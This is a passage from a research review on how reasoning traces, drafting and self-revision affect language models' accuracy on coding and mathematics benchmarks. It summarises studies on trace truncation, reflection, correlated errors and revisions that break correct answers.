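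An explanation that follows a program can't improve it, because the model has already written the program. The benefit must come from training, perhaps because the explanations help the model learn how code relates to the request. The result shows that imitating reasoning before code is not always the best way to train a code model. It provides little evidence about traces shaped by reinforcement learning, where the model can test and replace a draft and the reward depends on the final program.

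Prior training also affects whether a model can use written reasoning. In *Think Less, Code Better*, Ghoshal, Abdelhalim and colleagues asked small code models to reason before writing code. This improved the results of the base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B by 13.4% but lowered those of the instruction-tuned version by 15.2%. The two versions have the same architecture, so the difference must come from instruction tuning.

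## How much drafting improves code, and how much of that is revision

Comparing models that reason differently reveals little about drafting itself, because their training usually differs too. Better evidence comes from running the same model with and without a reasoning phase. This measures what the whole reasoning trace adds to the final program. To find out which part of the trace is responsible, researchers have had to cut traces short or test the answers inside them, mostly on mathematics problems.

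### One model with reasoning on and off

Huang and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B on 866 Python tasks from three benchmarks, five times with reasoning on and five times with it off. In HumanEval Pro and MBPP Pro, which extend two older sets of short problems, the model has to write the original function and then a harder one that calls it. In BugsInPy, a set of real bugs from open-source projects, the model rewrites a faulty function, and the repair counts only if it passes the project's tests.

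| | Tasks | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Median trace | Runs with a significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval Pro | 164 | 71.1% | 76.5% | 3,318 tokens | 2 of 5 |
| MBPP Pro | 374 | 68.1% | 69.5% | 2,221 tokens | 0 of 5 |
| BugsInPy | 328 | 3.5% | 7.9% | 3,469 tokens | 4 of 5 |

The significance test (McNemar's) checks whether reasoning turned more tasks from wrong to right than from right to wrong, by a margin larger than chance would explain. It ignores tasks with the same outcome in both settings. On average, with reasoning, the model succeeded on about nine more tasks in HumanEval Pro, five more in MBPP Pro and 14 more bugs in BugsInPy. The 95% confidence interval for MBPP Pro is −0.8 to 3.6 points, so reasoning may have made no difference there. On BugsInPy the success rate more than doubled, but the model still failed on more than 90% of the bugs.

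These gains took many reasoning tokens. Dividing the median trace length by the gain gives roughly 60,000 tokens for each additional HumanEval Pro task, 80,000 for each additional bug and 160,000 for each additional MBPP Pro task. The true figures are probably higher, because a few very long traces would raise the average above the median.

Longer traces did not consistently raise scores either. Four reasoning models scored between 76.0% and 77.1% on HumanEval Pro, although Qwen3-32B wrote about a third more than the others. On MBPP Pro, two of the others scored lower than Qwen3-32B did with its reasoning off. The similar scores on HumanEval Pro suggest that many of the unsolved tasks are hard for a reason that more drafting doesn't address, such as an unclear description.

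Leelar, Chorasiya and colleagues (2026) found similarly uneven effects on database questions in *Visible Reasoning Is Not a Universal Optimizer*. They switched reasoning on and off in Gemma 4 26B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and varied the wording of the question, the prompt and the programming language. Switching reasoning on or off made a significant difference in 16 of 96 comparisons. With the original wording and a plain prompt, reasoning raised Gemma's score from 19.7% to 26.3% in pandas, a Python library for tables, but only from 36.2% to 37.8% in the query language SQL. Gemini showed the same pattern on a smaller scale. A pandas program spells out a sequence of operations while an SQL query mainly describes the result, so there may have been more to work out in pandas. The software allowed up to two retries after failures, including crashes when the code ran, so these scores don't reflect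 first submissions alone.

### Harder problems and higher effort

Gains are much larger on contest problems. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on an open model family, compares three settings: no thinking, high effort and maximum effort. The figures below are for the larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. HMMT and Apex are sets of competition math problems, and Apex is the harder set. SWE Verified consists of real software issues and is the only row where the model had tools and could run code.

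| | No thinking | High | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 56.8% | 89.8% | 93.5% |
| Codeforces rating | not given | 2919 | 3206 |
| HMMT, February 2026 | 31.7% | 94.0% | 95.2% |
| Apex | 0.4% | 27.4% | 38.3% |
| SWE Verified | 73.6% | 79.4% | 80.6% |

High effort removed about three quarters of the failures on LiveCodeBench, while reasoning removed less than a fifth of Qwen3-32B's failures on HumanEval Pro. The smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained as much as the larger model, rising from 55.2% to 88.4% and then 91.6%.

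The three settings differ in more than the amount of thinking. The context window was 8,000 tokens without thinking, 128,000 at high effort and 384,000 at maximum, and maximum effort also had a lower length penalty than high effort during reinforcement learning. The report labels the LiveCodeBench scores as chain-of-thought results, so the model may have written some steps in its answer even with thinking off, which would make the measured gain too small. Still, these details can't easily explain a 33-point gap. *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (2026) lists a similar gap between two versions of Qwen3-235B, which scored 53.9% and 80.2% on LiveCodeBench, but those versions were trained separately.

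On LiveCodeBench, most of the improvement came from switching from no thinking to high effort, and maximum effort added only 3.7 points. Maximum effort added nearly 11 points on Apex, where high effort had left most problems unsolved, and 287 rating points on Codeforces. Under the usual rating formula, a contestant with a 287-point lead should finish ahead about 84% of the time. But the Codeforces rating allows up to ten submissions per problem, so it doesn't measure pass@1. Maximum effort did not help in *GameASG-Bench* (2026), where DeepSeek-V4-Flash could run code while building games. It used 37% more reasoning tokens than high effort and solved one fewer task.

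Reasoning therefore seems to help most on problems of intermediate difficulty, which the model can solve but not at the first attempt. It adds little when a direct answer is usually right, and little in absolute terms when the model fails with or without it, as on BugsInPy. This pattern comes from comparing different benchmarks, and partly different models. A stricter test would sort the problems in one coding benchmark by difficulty and run one model with and without reasoning. Leelar and colleagues did separate their questions by difficulty, and the effect varied with both difficulty and language.

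The strongest models have little room to improve on many familiar problems. *PerfArena* (2026) reports that six recent OpenAI and Anthropic models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, solve 94% to 99% of the problems that the practice site LeetCode rates as hard. Further drafting could raise those scores by at most six percentage points.

Reasoning can still make such models more consistent. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) compares effort levels over four attempts, using pass@4 and a stricter measure, pass^4, which counts a task only if all four attempts succeed. From low to high effort, pass@4 stayed close to 100%, while pass^4 rose from 35.3% to 67.6% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and from 63.1% to 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon. On mathematical and algorithmic tasks, Gemini 4 Carbon's pass^4 rose from 55.1% to 97.5%. The exam doesn't test writing programs, but this kind of consistency would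 benefit someone who asks for a program once and uses it.

### Two parts of the gain

A reasoning trace can improve a program before or after the first complete draft. Let d be the share of tasks that a model solves by answering directly, a the share for which the first complete draft in its trace is right, and s the share that it finally solves after reasoning. Then

s − d = (a − d) + (s − a)

The first bracket covers everything before the first complete draft, including choosing a method, working through examples, and abandoning half-written functions. The second is the net effect of reflection, meaning the share of drafts it repairs minus the share it spoils. Comparing a model with reasoning on and off gives only the total on the left. For LiveCodeBench that total is 33 points, which could come from good first drafts or from repairs to bad ones.

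### Cutting the trace after the first code

Huang and colleagues came closest to separating the effects of drafting and revision on code. They took one stored reasoning trace per task from each of four reasoning models and cut it short in several ways. Qwen3-32B, with its own reasoning turned off, then wrote the program from what was left. One rule cut the trace shortly after the first complete function with a return statement, which removed about 40% of the text on HumanEval Pro.

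| Model that wrote the trace | Full trace | First half | First quarter | Up to the first code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76.8% | 74.2% | 72.0% | 73.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 79.3% | 76.2% | 72.4% | 77.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 78.7% | 79.1% | 76.4% | 78.5% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 77.4% | 75.8% | 74.0% | 76.8% |

No shortened trace did significantly worse than the full one, here or on MBPP Pro. This result alone does not establish that the second half of a trace is unnecessary or that revision after the first code achieves nothing.

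The test was too weak to support that conclusion. Huang and colleagues ran 180 comparisons and applied the Holm correction, which guards against chance findings when there are many tests. For any result to be significant, the smallest p-value had to be below 0.05/180, or about 0.0003. McNemar's test can reach that level only if the cut makes at least 13 solved tasks fail, or more if it also fixes some. On HumanEval Pro, 13 tasks are 8% of the set, while switching reasoning on had gained 5.4 points. The cut could therefore have erased the entire average gain from reasoning without producing a significant result.

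Shortening the trace seems to lower scores slightly. In the table, 11 of the 12 shortened versions score below the full trace. Qwen3-32B is the only one of the four models with a score for direct answers. It averaged 71.1% with direct answers, 73.8% with the trace up to the first code, and 76.8% with the full trace, so about half of its gain came after the first code. That 3-point difference amounts to only five tasks and could easily be chance. On MBPP Pro, the same cut lowered the score for two models and raised it for the other two, by at most 1.6 points.

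Qwen3-32B scored 72.0% when given the first quarter of its traces, hardly better than with no trace. If that result holds up, restating the task and picking a method are not enough, and the model also has to work through the method.

The rule for finding the first code also has a weakness, because each task asks for two functions and the simpler one, which the harder one calls, would satisfy the rule. The cut may therefore often come before the model has drafted the harder function, in which case some of the loss would come from missing first drafts rather than missing revision. Another rule, which stopped a trace once it began to repeat earlier wording, removed only 2% to 6% of the text in function-writing tasks, so the later parts of these traces rarely repeat the earlier parts word for word.

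### What happens after the first answer in mathematics

Mathematical answers are easier to track, since a trace may give a numerical answer several times and a program can check each one. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) tracked answers in traces from eight open reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters, using 3,427 traces per model on five sets of competition problems. A language model marked every line that gave a candidate answer, and human judges accepted 94% of a sample of 426 markings.

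The researchers treated the text between one candidate answer and the next as one reflection. Over 90% of reflections were confirmatory, meaning that a right answer stayed right or a wrong answer stayed the same. Corrective reflections, which turned a wrong answer into a right one, usually made up less than 2%. Reflection used between a sixth and almost half of all tokens, depending on the model, but the final answer was right only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points more often than the first. Thinking raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score on HMMT by more than 60 points. The models and problems differ, but reflection seems unlikely to account for most of a gain that large.

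The 2% figure is easy to misread. It is a share of all reflections, most of which follow an answer that is already right and leave nothing to correct. A more useful figure is the share of wrong first answers that reflection repairs. A lower limit for it follows from the scores, as the net gain divided by the share of first answers that were wrong. For DeepSeek-R1-0528, the largest model in the study, this gives:

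| | Tokens before first answer | Tokens after | First answer right | Final answer right | Wrong first answers repaired, net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math500 | 2,241 | 2,194 | 95.2% | 98.4% | 67% |
| Olympiad Bench | 6,586 | 3,100 | 78.4% | 82.6% | 19% |
| AMC | 6,065 | 3,267 | 96.4% | 95.8% | none |
| AIME 2024 | 9,232 | 3,450 | 89.6% | 90.0% | 4% |
| AIME 2025 | 11,823 | 3,558 | 85.8% | 86.2% | 3% |

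A small average gain can include a large gain on one benchmark. Across the eight models, reflection added between 3.4 and 8.6 points on Olympiad Bench, but at most 2.1 on AIME 2024, where one model scored lower with it. The benefit does not simply increase with difficulty, because it was small on the two AIME sets, which Kang and colleagues class as the harder ones. One plausible reason is that many errors on easier problems are slips that a second look can catch, while errors on hard problems more often lie in the approach.

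Some of the repairs may not be real, because about 6% of the marked candidates were faulty, more than the 4.8% of first answers that count as wrong on Math500. Judging by the marked lines, 72.7% of Qwen3-8B's first answers on Olympiad Bench were right, compared with 80.3% of its final answers. But the model scored 76.9% when Kang and colleagues stopped it as soon as a detector found an answer. The detector was a different model and may have stopped some traces late, but perhaps half of the apparent gain from reflection came from how the researchers identified first answers.

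### What training on reflections teaches

If reflection changes so little, it is odd that models learn so much from long traces full of it. To investigate, Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on six datasets of traces. They cut the traces in the first dataset after one candidate answer, those in the second after two, and so on up to six. Every trace ended in the right answer, and each dataset had 28 million tokens. Because traces with six candidates were longer, that dataset covered only about half as many problems as the one with a single candidate.

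Despite this, the models trained on six candidates scored 4.05 points higher on average when the traces came from Qwen3-8B. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of these points and reflection for 0.3. With traces from DeepSeek-R1, the gain was 3.8 points, including 1.15 from reflection.

A second experiment varied the share of training traces that contained a real correction, from none to all. Each model's accuracy stayed within 1.7 points and showed no trend. The chance that a right candidate would follow a wrong one stayed at about 4% to 6%. In two models compared before and after reinforcement learning, the gains also came mostly from better first answers. First answers improved by 7.7 points in the 7-billion-parameter model and 4.6 in the 32-billion one, while the contribution of reflection grew by 0.1 and 0.3 points.

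Kang and colleagues suggest that traces with many reflections show a model several routes to the same solution, which helps it solve new problems. Alternatively, the model may learn from these traces how to check its work, and then do so before stating any answer. Their experiments do not distinguish between these explanations. If the second is correct, revision would contribute to the better first answers.

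### Bad openings and later solutions

Other studies also find that the early part of a trace matters most, but they differ on how well models recover from a bad start. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* sampled 64 traces for each of 60 AIME questions and treated the text before the first "Alternatively" as the first step. For a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, final accuracy averaged 40% lower when that step on its own led to a wrong answer. The researchers also altered openings by changing only the number in an otherwise correct conclusion, by 1 or 10. The distilled model's accuracy fell from 94.8% to 28.5%, and Qwen3-8B's from 71.4% to 37.0%.

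These are small models, and the altered opening is unusually persuasive because all the reasoning around the wrong number is sound. The same researchers also built a test from 53 competition questions with flawed first steps that a model had actually written, keeping only steps that two smaller models had failed to recover from. Most of the eight models tested lost 3.7 to 11.4 points compared with starting fresh, and the largest, Qwen3-235B, lost nothing. The losses were limited partly because the questions were very hard (Qwen3-235B solved 47.2%), so scores had less room to fall.

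*FoE* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) goes further and argues that later solutions in a trace do more harm than good. On AIME 2025 and a set of science questions, it reports that a right solution followed a wrong first one in 0.9% to 7.1% of cases, while a wrong solution followed a right first one in 13.0% to 21.2%. But these percentages exclude cases in which both solutions were right. If those made up 70% of the total, for example, a reported 15% would be only 4.5% of all cases. Kang and colleagues found no such harm for Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025, where its final answers were 2.9 points better than its first ones. Jiang and colleagues compared the first solution with later ones rather than with the final answer, and a model can write a poor second solution but still submit the first.

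*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* examined the checks that follow a first answer in mathematics. DeepSeek-R1 corrected five wrong answers, but only by changing their format. QwQ corrected none and made three right answers wrong. The checks mostly repeated the earlier reasoning without examining why it might be wrong.

The researchers then took 62 traces in which one of these models had failed to correct a wrong answer. They cut each trace after that answer and prompted the model to look for the cause of the error, consider alternatives and adjust its strategy. This led to the right answer in 43 cases, which suggests that the models had the ability to revise but seldom used it well. However, the researchers used the prompt only where they knew the answer was wrong, so we don't know how many right answers it would spoil. They also didn't compare the prompt with a fresh attempt, which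 might have solved some of the 62 problems too. Newer models may check their work better. In MiniMax-M2, self-checking was more common in traces that ended in a right answer, which was not the case for DeepSeek-R1.

### Revision before the first complete draft

All the counts of reflection begin after the model has stated an answer. Suppose a model drafting `top_words` notices the missing parameter halfway through and starts the function again, so its first complete function is correct. A study of only complete answers would count this as a correct first try and miss the abandoned draft. In the equation, this revision belongs to the first bracket.

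A model can have plenty of room to revise before its first answer. On AIME 2025, DeepSeek-R1-0528 wrote almost 12,000 tokens before its first answer, about five times as many as on Math500. An experiment in *FoE* suggests that this is also when revision works best. *FoE* pointed out an early error to Qwen3-8B at different moments in its trace. While the model was still working on its first solution, it properly corrected the error 67.1% of the time. During later solutions, it changed the wording but kept the faulty logic in 64.2% of cases, and left the error alone in another 31.1%. Kang and colleagues' results therefore limit how much a model can gain by continuing after it has an answer, but leave open how much it gains from changing course earlier.

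It is also uncertain how far results from mathematics carry over to code. Revising a complete draft could help more in programming, because a program may fail only on an empty list and need just one extra line, whereas a wrong number usually gives no hint of where the mistake lies. But a model that cannot run its code may overlook this case. The evidence from code is thin. In *ReflexiCoder*, most of the trained model's gain did not depend on the extra reflection round, but the model could still revise inside its trace. Huang and colleagues cut traces after the first code, and their results are compatible with later revision contributing none of the gain or half of it.

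For mathematics, then, most of the benefit of reasoning comes before the first complete answer. The same is probably true of code, though it is less certain how much of the benefit comes afterward. For both, it is unknown how much of the earlier benefit comes from good planning and how much from abandoned attempts.

### An experiment that would settle the question for code

A decisive experiment would use a model whose reasoning is visible and can be switched off, and test it on contest problems of graded difficulty, including some it can solve directly and many it can't. Researchers would save every complete program in each trace and run it against the hidden tests without showing the model the results. This would give d, a and s for each level of difficulty, along with the share of wrong drafts the model repaired and the share of correct drafts it broke.

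A benchmark may have too few tasks to reliably detect a small gain from reflection. Suppose that reflection repairs the program in 6.5% of tasks and breaks it in 3.5%, a net gain of three percentage points. An experiment with a single comparison would need about 870 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting this gain at the usual 5% significance level, and HumanEval Pro has 164.

Measuring the effect of revision before the first complete draft would require an intervention. Wherever a model abandons a plan or a half-written function, researchers could copy the trace up to that point and continue it in two ways, letting the model change course in one set of continuations and making it finish what it had started in the other. The difference in pass rates would measure the benefit of changing course. A third set could start again from an empty trace with the same number of tokens left. If these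 fresh starts did as well as the continuations that changed course, the benefit would come from having another attempt rather than from anything in the abandoned draft.

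## Errors that survive repeated revision

When a reasoning model discards a draft and writes another, a slip in the first draft often won't recur. But the same network generates each draft from the same request, so a mistake that follows from a false belief will probably recur however many drafts the model writes.

### Random and systematic errors

A random error is one that the same model would often avoid in a fresh attempt. A systematic error recurs in nearly every attempt because the same cause affects them all. A model's pass@1 doesn't show how many of its failures are of each kind.

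Suppose a model always fails on 20% of tasks and fails a quarter of the time on each of the others. With one try, it fails on 40% of tasks (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25). With four tries and a perfect judge to pick out any program that works, it still fails on about 20.3% (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25⁴). Someone who knew only the 40% figure and assumed the tries were independent would expect about 2.6% (0.4⁴).

| Tries | Tasks still failing | Expected from independent tries |
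|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| 2 | 25.0% | 16.0% |
| 3 | 21.3% | 6.4% |
| 4 | 20.3% | 2.6% |

Let qᵢ be the probability that one try at task i fails. After k tries, the share of unsolved tasks is the average of qᵢᵏ, which is higher than the kth power of the average qᵢ whenever the tasks differ in difficulty. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one sample and still left 29.8% unsolved after a hundred. If the tasks had all been equally difficult, a hundred independent tries would have left almost none unsolved. The difference between errors that persist and errors that more tries fix is a matter of degree, since a task that fails 99% of the time will probably stay unsolved after four tries but will almost certainly be solved within a thousand.

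A reasoning model must judge its own drafts, and it does so imperfectly. Suppose it accepts a fifth of the wrong drafts, rejects a tenth of the right ones, and submits the fourth draft if it has rejected the first three. In the same example, it fails on 25.8% of tasks. Perfect judgement would lower this by only 5.5 points, to 20.3%, because in almost all the remaining failures every draft is wrong.

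### How far attempts share their errors

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured how often programs fail on the same tests. They selected 224 contest-style problems, leaving out those too easy or too hard to reveal differences between programs. They gave these to twelve models in five programming languages, with three different prompts. They generated five programs for each combination, about 200,000 in total, and discarded those that failed any of three basic tests.

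Their measure compares the number of shared failures with what chance would produce. If two programs each fail four of ten tests independently, they will share 4 × 4 / 10 = 1.6 failures on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8. If they fail the same four, the score is (4 − 1.6) / 0.8 = 3, the highest possible with ten tests. The average over all pairs was 2.04 for ordinary inputs and 3.39 for edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows. Part of that rise occurs because there are more edge-case tests, about 21 per problem, which raises the highest possible score to about 4.4. The measure also treats all tests as equally hard, so two unrelated programs that both fail a difficult test will score as somewhat similar.

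Nogueira and colleagues let groups of programs vote, counting a test as passed if most of the group passed it. With five programs, voting gave 44% of the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently. When all five came from one model, it gave only 24%. Asking the models to reason step by step, or to find an unconventional solution, barely changed how often their programs failed together.

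The drafts in a reasoning trace also come from one model, but each draft can respond to the one before it, so the voting results don't give an exact figure for drafts. The results do suggest that telling a model to think differently is a weak remedy.

Programs from different models failed together less often, but still far more often than chance would predict. Nogueira and colleagues found that the stronger models had the most distinctive failures. In contrast, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models more often chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions, as did models from the same developer. This may be because some wrong options are nearly right, and better models are especially likely to choose them. Nogueira and colleagues did not test the largest frontier models, so it is uncertain how much those models' coding errors overlap.

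### Where systematic errors come from

An error can survive repeated revision if it comes from how the model interprets the request. Besides its missing import and parameter, `top_words` has a flaw that drafting might never expose. It splits the text at spaces, so it counts "end" and "end." as different words. If the model assumes that a word is anything between two spaces, every draft will repeat the flaw. Checking the code by hand won't reveal it either, because the model will use the same assumption to work out the expected answer.

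A misreading can also cause many different failures. Nogueira and colleagues inspected about 650 partly correct programs by hand. One problem asked whether values on a grid were connected, and its 34 partly correct programs failed in 16 different patterns. Most of them had the same fault, relying on overall quantities such as the size of the grid instead of where the values lay. A model that patched each failing case separately could revise such a program many times without fixing that fault.

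Missing or outdated knowledge has a similar effect. Version 2.0 of the Python library pandas, released in 2023, removed the `append` method from its tables. A model that learned mostly from older code may call this method in every draft, and rereading won't help, because the line matches what the model has learned about the library. A model can also import a nonexistent package with a plausible name. The program then fails on its first run, unless someone has registered a package under that name, in which case the user may install a stranger's code. Mistaken beliefs about libraries can also lead to bad revisions. For example, QwQ-32B rewrote a query because it had misunderstood what `None` means in rdflib.

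*Unreliable in Practice?* (2026) examined 86,726 programs, written by seven models in four compiled languages, that had failed to compile or crashed. The types of error differed strongly between models and languages, and even the largest models often made simple mistakes. The differences between models suggest that habits or gaps in knowledge play a part, since mere slips should be more alike across models. However, the study included only failed programs, so it cannot show how often models make these errors or whether a second draft would repeat them.

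Some habits are hard to correct because the program appears to work. A model might look up a user in a database like this:

```python
cursor.execute(f"SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '{name}'")
```

This line works for "Alice". But it pastes the name into the command, so someone who enters `x' OR '1'='1` receives the records of every user. The safe version passes the name separately:

```python
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ?", (name,))
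```

If the tests contain only ordinary names, both versions pass. Reinforcement learning with such tests does not reward the second more than the first, and a model that has learned the first as the normal way to write a query will not identify it as something to revise.

Nogueira and colleagues measured coding habits that make programs fail tests. On one problem, many programs ran out of time on large inputs because they repeated a step K times instead of using a direct formula. Four models wrote 209 of the 254 programs with this fault, and the strongest models wrote none. Since one model can systematically make an error that another never makes, such an error is weak evidence about the limits of drafting in general.

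These errors are all harder to remove when the checker relies on the same false assumption as the writer. If three readings each had an independent 30% chance of missing an error, only 2.7% of errors would survive all three. But if the same false assumption makes the model miss an error every time, the third reading is no more likely to catch it than the first. This may be why the models in Tsui's study rarely caught their own uncorrected errors, even when those errors appeared in a user's message. Tests that a model writes for its own program can contain the same misunderstanding as the program.

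### Repeating the same kind of failure

In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) tested whether models repeat a kind of failure after reflecting on it. Eight models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had to supply trick questions rather than code. The questions had to be in the style of the Cognitive Reflection Test, a psychological test whose questions have an obvious but wrong answer, and could not be copied from it. Three of the eight models also judged the results. When a question failed, the model that supplied it explained the failure, wrote itself some advice and tried again.

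Of the retries that failed, 85.4% failed in the same category as before. Each failed question led to four retries, or about 790 in total. Roughly 27% of all retries succeeded, and about 61% failed in the original category again. The average share of valid questions rose from 23.0% to 44.1%.

A few categories account for most of the failures, so many repeats would occur by chance. Weatherhead and colleagues estimate that chance would produce a repeat rate of 74.7%, about 11 percentage points below the observed rate. The categories are also broad, so a model that copied one known riddle and then a different one would count as repeating itself.

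The experiment suggests that much of the benefit came from having another try. A plain retry, with no reflection, did about as well as two of the three kinds of written advice, and only a full explanation of the failure did better. The paper also reports that reasoning models gained less than the others, but its results for individual models show little difference, with both groups gaining about 22 percentage points on average.

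In one case, a false belief survived reflection. OpenAI's o4-mini proposed a riddle about lily pads that multiply across a lake, reasoning that the riddle was widely shared but not part of the test. It is actually one of the test's standard questions. After the failure, the model submitted the riddle again with the same justification. It understood the rule against using questions from the test, but it still didn't recognize that this riddle was one of them.

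### Damage that five repair passes left in place

Coding models can also accept a false diagnosis from the user. Jaiswal, Divy and colleagues (2026), in *Obey, Diverge, Collapse*, gave five models 538 faulty Python programs to fix. In one condition, an instruction identified the real bug. In another, it confidently attributed the failure to an unrelated part of the program. The table shows how many programs passed all their tests afterwards.

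| | Correct instruction | Misleading instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 96.3% | 85.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.1% | 60.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 90.0% | 65.6% |
| GLM-5 | 86.6% | 56.1% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 73.8% | 58.2% |

When the researchers separately asked the models whether the misleading instructions identified the real bug, the models mostly said no. Jaiswal and colleagues conclude that models recognise a wrong instruction and follow it anyway, which they call "Blind Obedience". The drop in the table is large, but the term is too strong, because every model still fixed more than half of the programs despite the bad advice.

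The researchers next selected programs that the misleading instruction had caused to fail more tests than before. They gave the model up to five more misleading instructions, then let it repair the programs that still failed. It had five passes to do this, with no instruction but with a failing test shown each time. Most of the programs never recovered, and Jaiswal and colleagues call the damage irrecoverable.

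Jaiswal and colleagues attribute the low recovery rate in the last stage to the damaged starting point, but their design does not justify that conclusion. The last stage contained only programs that had already resisted several rounds, so a low recovery rate was likely from the start. They compare it with repairs that began from the original faulty programs, but the two tests used different selections of problems. A fair comparison would give the model the same problems with an empty file, especially since *Try Again, Don't Look Back* found that merely seeing a failed program can make small models do worse.

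The software also limited each response to 5,000 tokens and counted a case as unrecovered if the model reached the limit without producing usable code. This undermines the claim that even thinking models could not repair the damage, because the researchers report that most models at higher reasoning levels used up their tokens before writing any code. Valid traces from DeepSeek-R1-0528 averaged about 7,100 tokens in Yin and colleagues' sample, so a limit of 5,000 would cut off many ordinary traces. GPT-5.3 Codex kept producing code at higher levels, but its results did not improve much, which is better evidence that more reasoning helped little on these tasks.

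Qwen3-Coder recovered one program in three passes, but its "damaged" starting point was an empty file left by an earlier response that had run out of tokens. In another case, it introduced a mistake into a formula during its first repair pass and never found it. The clearest systematic error occurred in the comparison group, which received no misleading instruction. On a problem about routes down a ski slope, Qwen3-Coder returned the same program for five passes and failed all 100 tests each time, although it was given an example of the wrong output.

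### When revision makes the result worse

Revision can also replace a right program with a wrong one. The formula used earlier for training gives the accuracy after one revision, with a for the share of right first drafts, f for the share of wrong ones fixed and g for the share of right ones spoiled:

a(1 − g) + (1 − a)f

With a = 0.70, f = 0.10 and g = 0.05, it falls to 0.695. The model fixes a wrong draft twice as readily as it spoils a right one, but it has more than twice as many right drafts to spoil. If it keeps revising at these rates, accuracy approaches the point where the two flows balance. Setting ag = (1 − a)f gives

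a = f / (f + g)

which is about 0.667 here. Revision helps only while accuracy is below that point.

*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives this result and shows that each round multiplies the distance to the settling point by 1 − f − g, or 0.85 in the example. The predicted curve closely fit the results of five rounds of revision by older models such as GPT-4 Turbo and Llama3-8B, on tasks that included HumanEval.

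The formula also predicts that accuracy will reach 100% if a perfect judge keeps the model from breaking correct answers. This assumes that every task has some chance of being fixed. The assumption is safe for yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, which make up several of Yang and colleagues' datasets, because repeated guessing will eventually find the right option. It fails for systematic errors. In the worked example with four tries, the second try fixes 37.5% of the remaining failures, the third 15% and the fourth only 4.4%, because a shrinking share of the remaining tasks can be fixed. A constant f estimated from the first round would greatly overestimate later gains.

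The more often a model's first answers are right, the better its reviser must be to raise accuracy. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, points out that when 75% of first answers are right, the share of wrong answers the reviser fixes must be more than three times the share of right answers it breaks. When 95% are right, it must be more than 19 times that share. In one of Reitich's experiments, a model revised 357 programs that already passed their tests in MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, and broke 28 of them (7.8%). If 95% of first drafts were right, revising every draft with that breakage rate would lose about 7.5 percentage points of accuracy and gain at most five. When the reviser also received helper material from another model, it broke 100 of the 357. The experiment included no failing programs, so it can't show how many the material might have helped to fix.

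A second model can make different errors from the first, but its solutions also have to be accurate enough to help. Reitich had Llama 3.2 and Mistral solve 500 arithmetic problems with and without each other's worked solutions. Llama's accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4% with Mistral's solutions, while Mistral's rose from 34.6% to 85.2% with Llama's.

*MatSciBench* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger example, from outside programming, of revision doing harm. Five models without a reasoning phase answered questions in materials science, looked for problems in their answers, and revised them. They made 342 answers worse and 233 better, a net loss of 2.1 percentage points. In 69.6% of the answers made worse, the main cause was that the model wrongly criticized something correct. The models simply repeated 56.1% of the answers that were wrong both before and after revision.

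The loss was 2.6 points on easy questions and 1.1 on hard ones. Under the formula, harm can shrink as questions get harder because there are fewer correct answers to lose and more wrong ones to fix. The next table compares these results with Kumar and colleagues' results for Gemini 1.0 Pro, from their work on training models to revise. The settling points are extrapolations that assume constant rates.

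| | First answer right | Wrong answers fixed, f | Right answers spoiled, g | After one revision | Settling point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five models, MatSciBench | 67% | 14% | 10% | 65% | 58% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro, HumanEval, before training | 54% | 17% | 9% | 57% | 65% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro, HumanEval, after training | 52% | 32% | 6% | 65% | 85% |

Before training, Gemini's rates were fairly similar to those on MatSciBench. Revision helped Gemini mainly because its first programs were worse. Training then improved both rates, so harmful revision isn't inevitable in language models. The reasoning models that Kang and colleagues studied in mathematics also did slightly better, on average, after reflection.

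*Refining Over Resampling* (2026) observes that revision can reduce the number of correct answers and still improve the results of a majority vote. Suppose a model answers two questions five times each. All five answers to the first question are correct, and revision spoils two of them. Only two answers to the second are correct, and revision fixes one of the other three. The total number of correct answers falls from seven to six, but a majority vote now gets both questions right instead of one. A model that writes one trace and submits one program doesn't get this benefit, because it has only one answer.

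### Rejecting code that works

Before a model breaks a correct draft, it has usually misjudged the draft as wrong. Jin and Chen (2025), in *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, gave three models programs that were known to be correct and asked whether each program met its description. One prompt asked only for yes or no, a second also asked the model to explain and fix any fault, and a third made it list the requirements first. The table gives the share of correct programs that the models rejected under each prompt.

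| | HumanEval, yes or no | HumanEval, with fix | HumanEval, requirements first | MBPP, yes or no | MBPP, with fix | MBPP, requirements first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47.6% | 89.0% | 28.0% | 36.3% | 69.1% | 51.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40.9% | 47.0% | 32.3% | 33.5% | 38.5% | 30.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22.0% | 33.0% | 17.1% | 43.1% | 44.7% | 33.9% |

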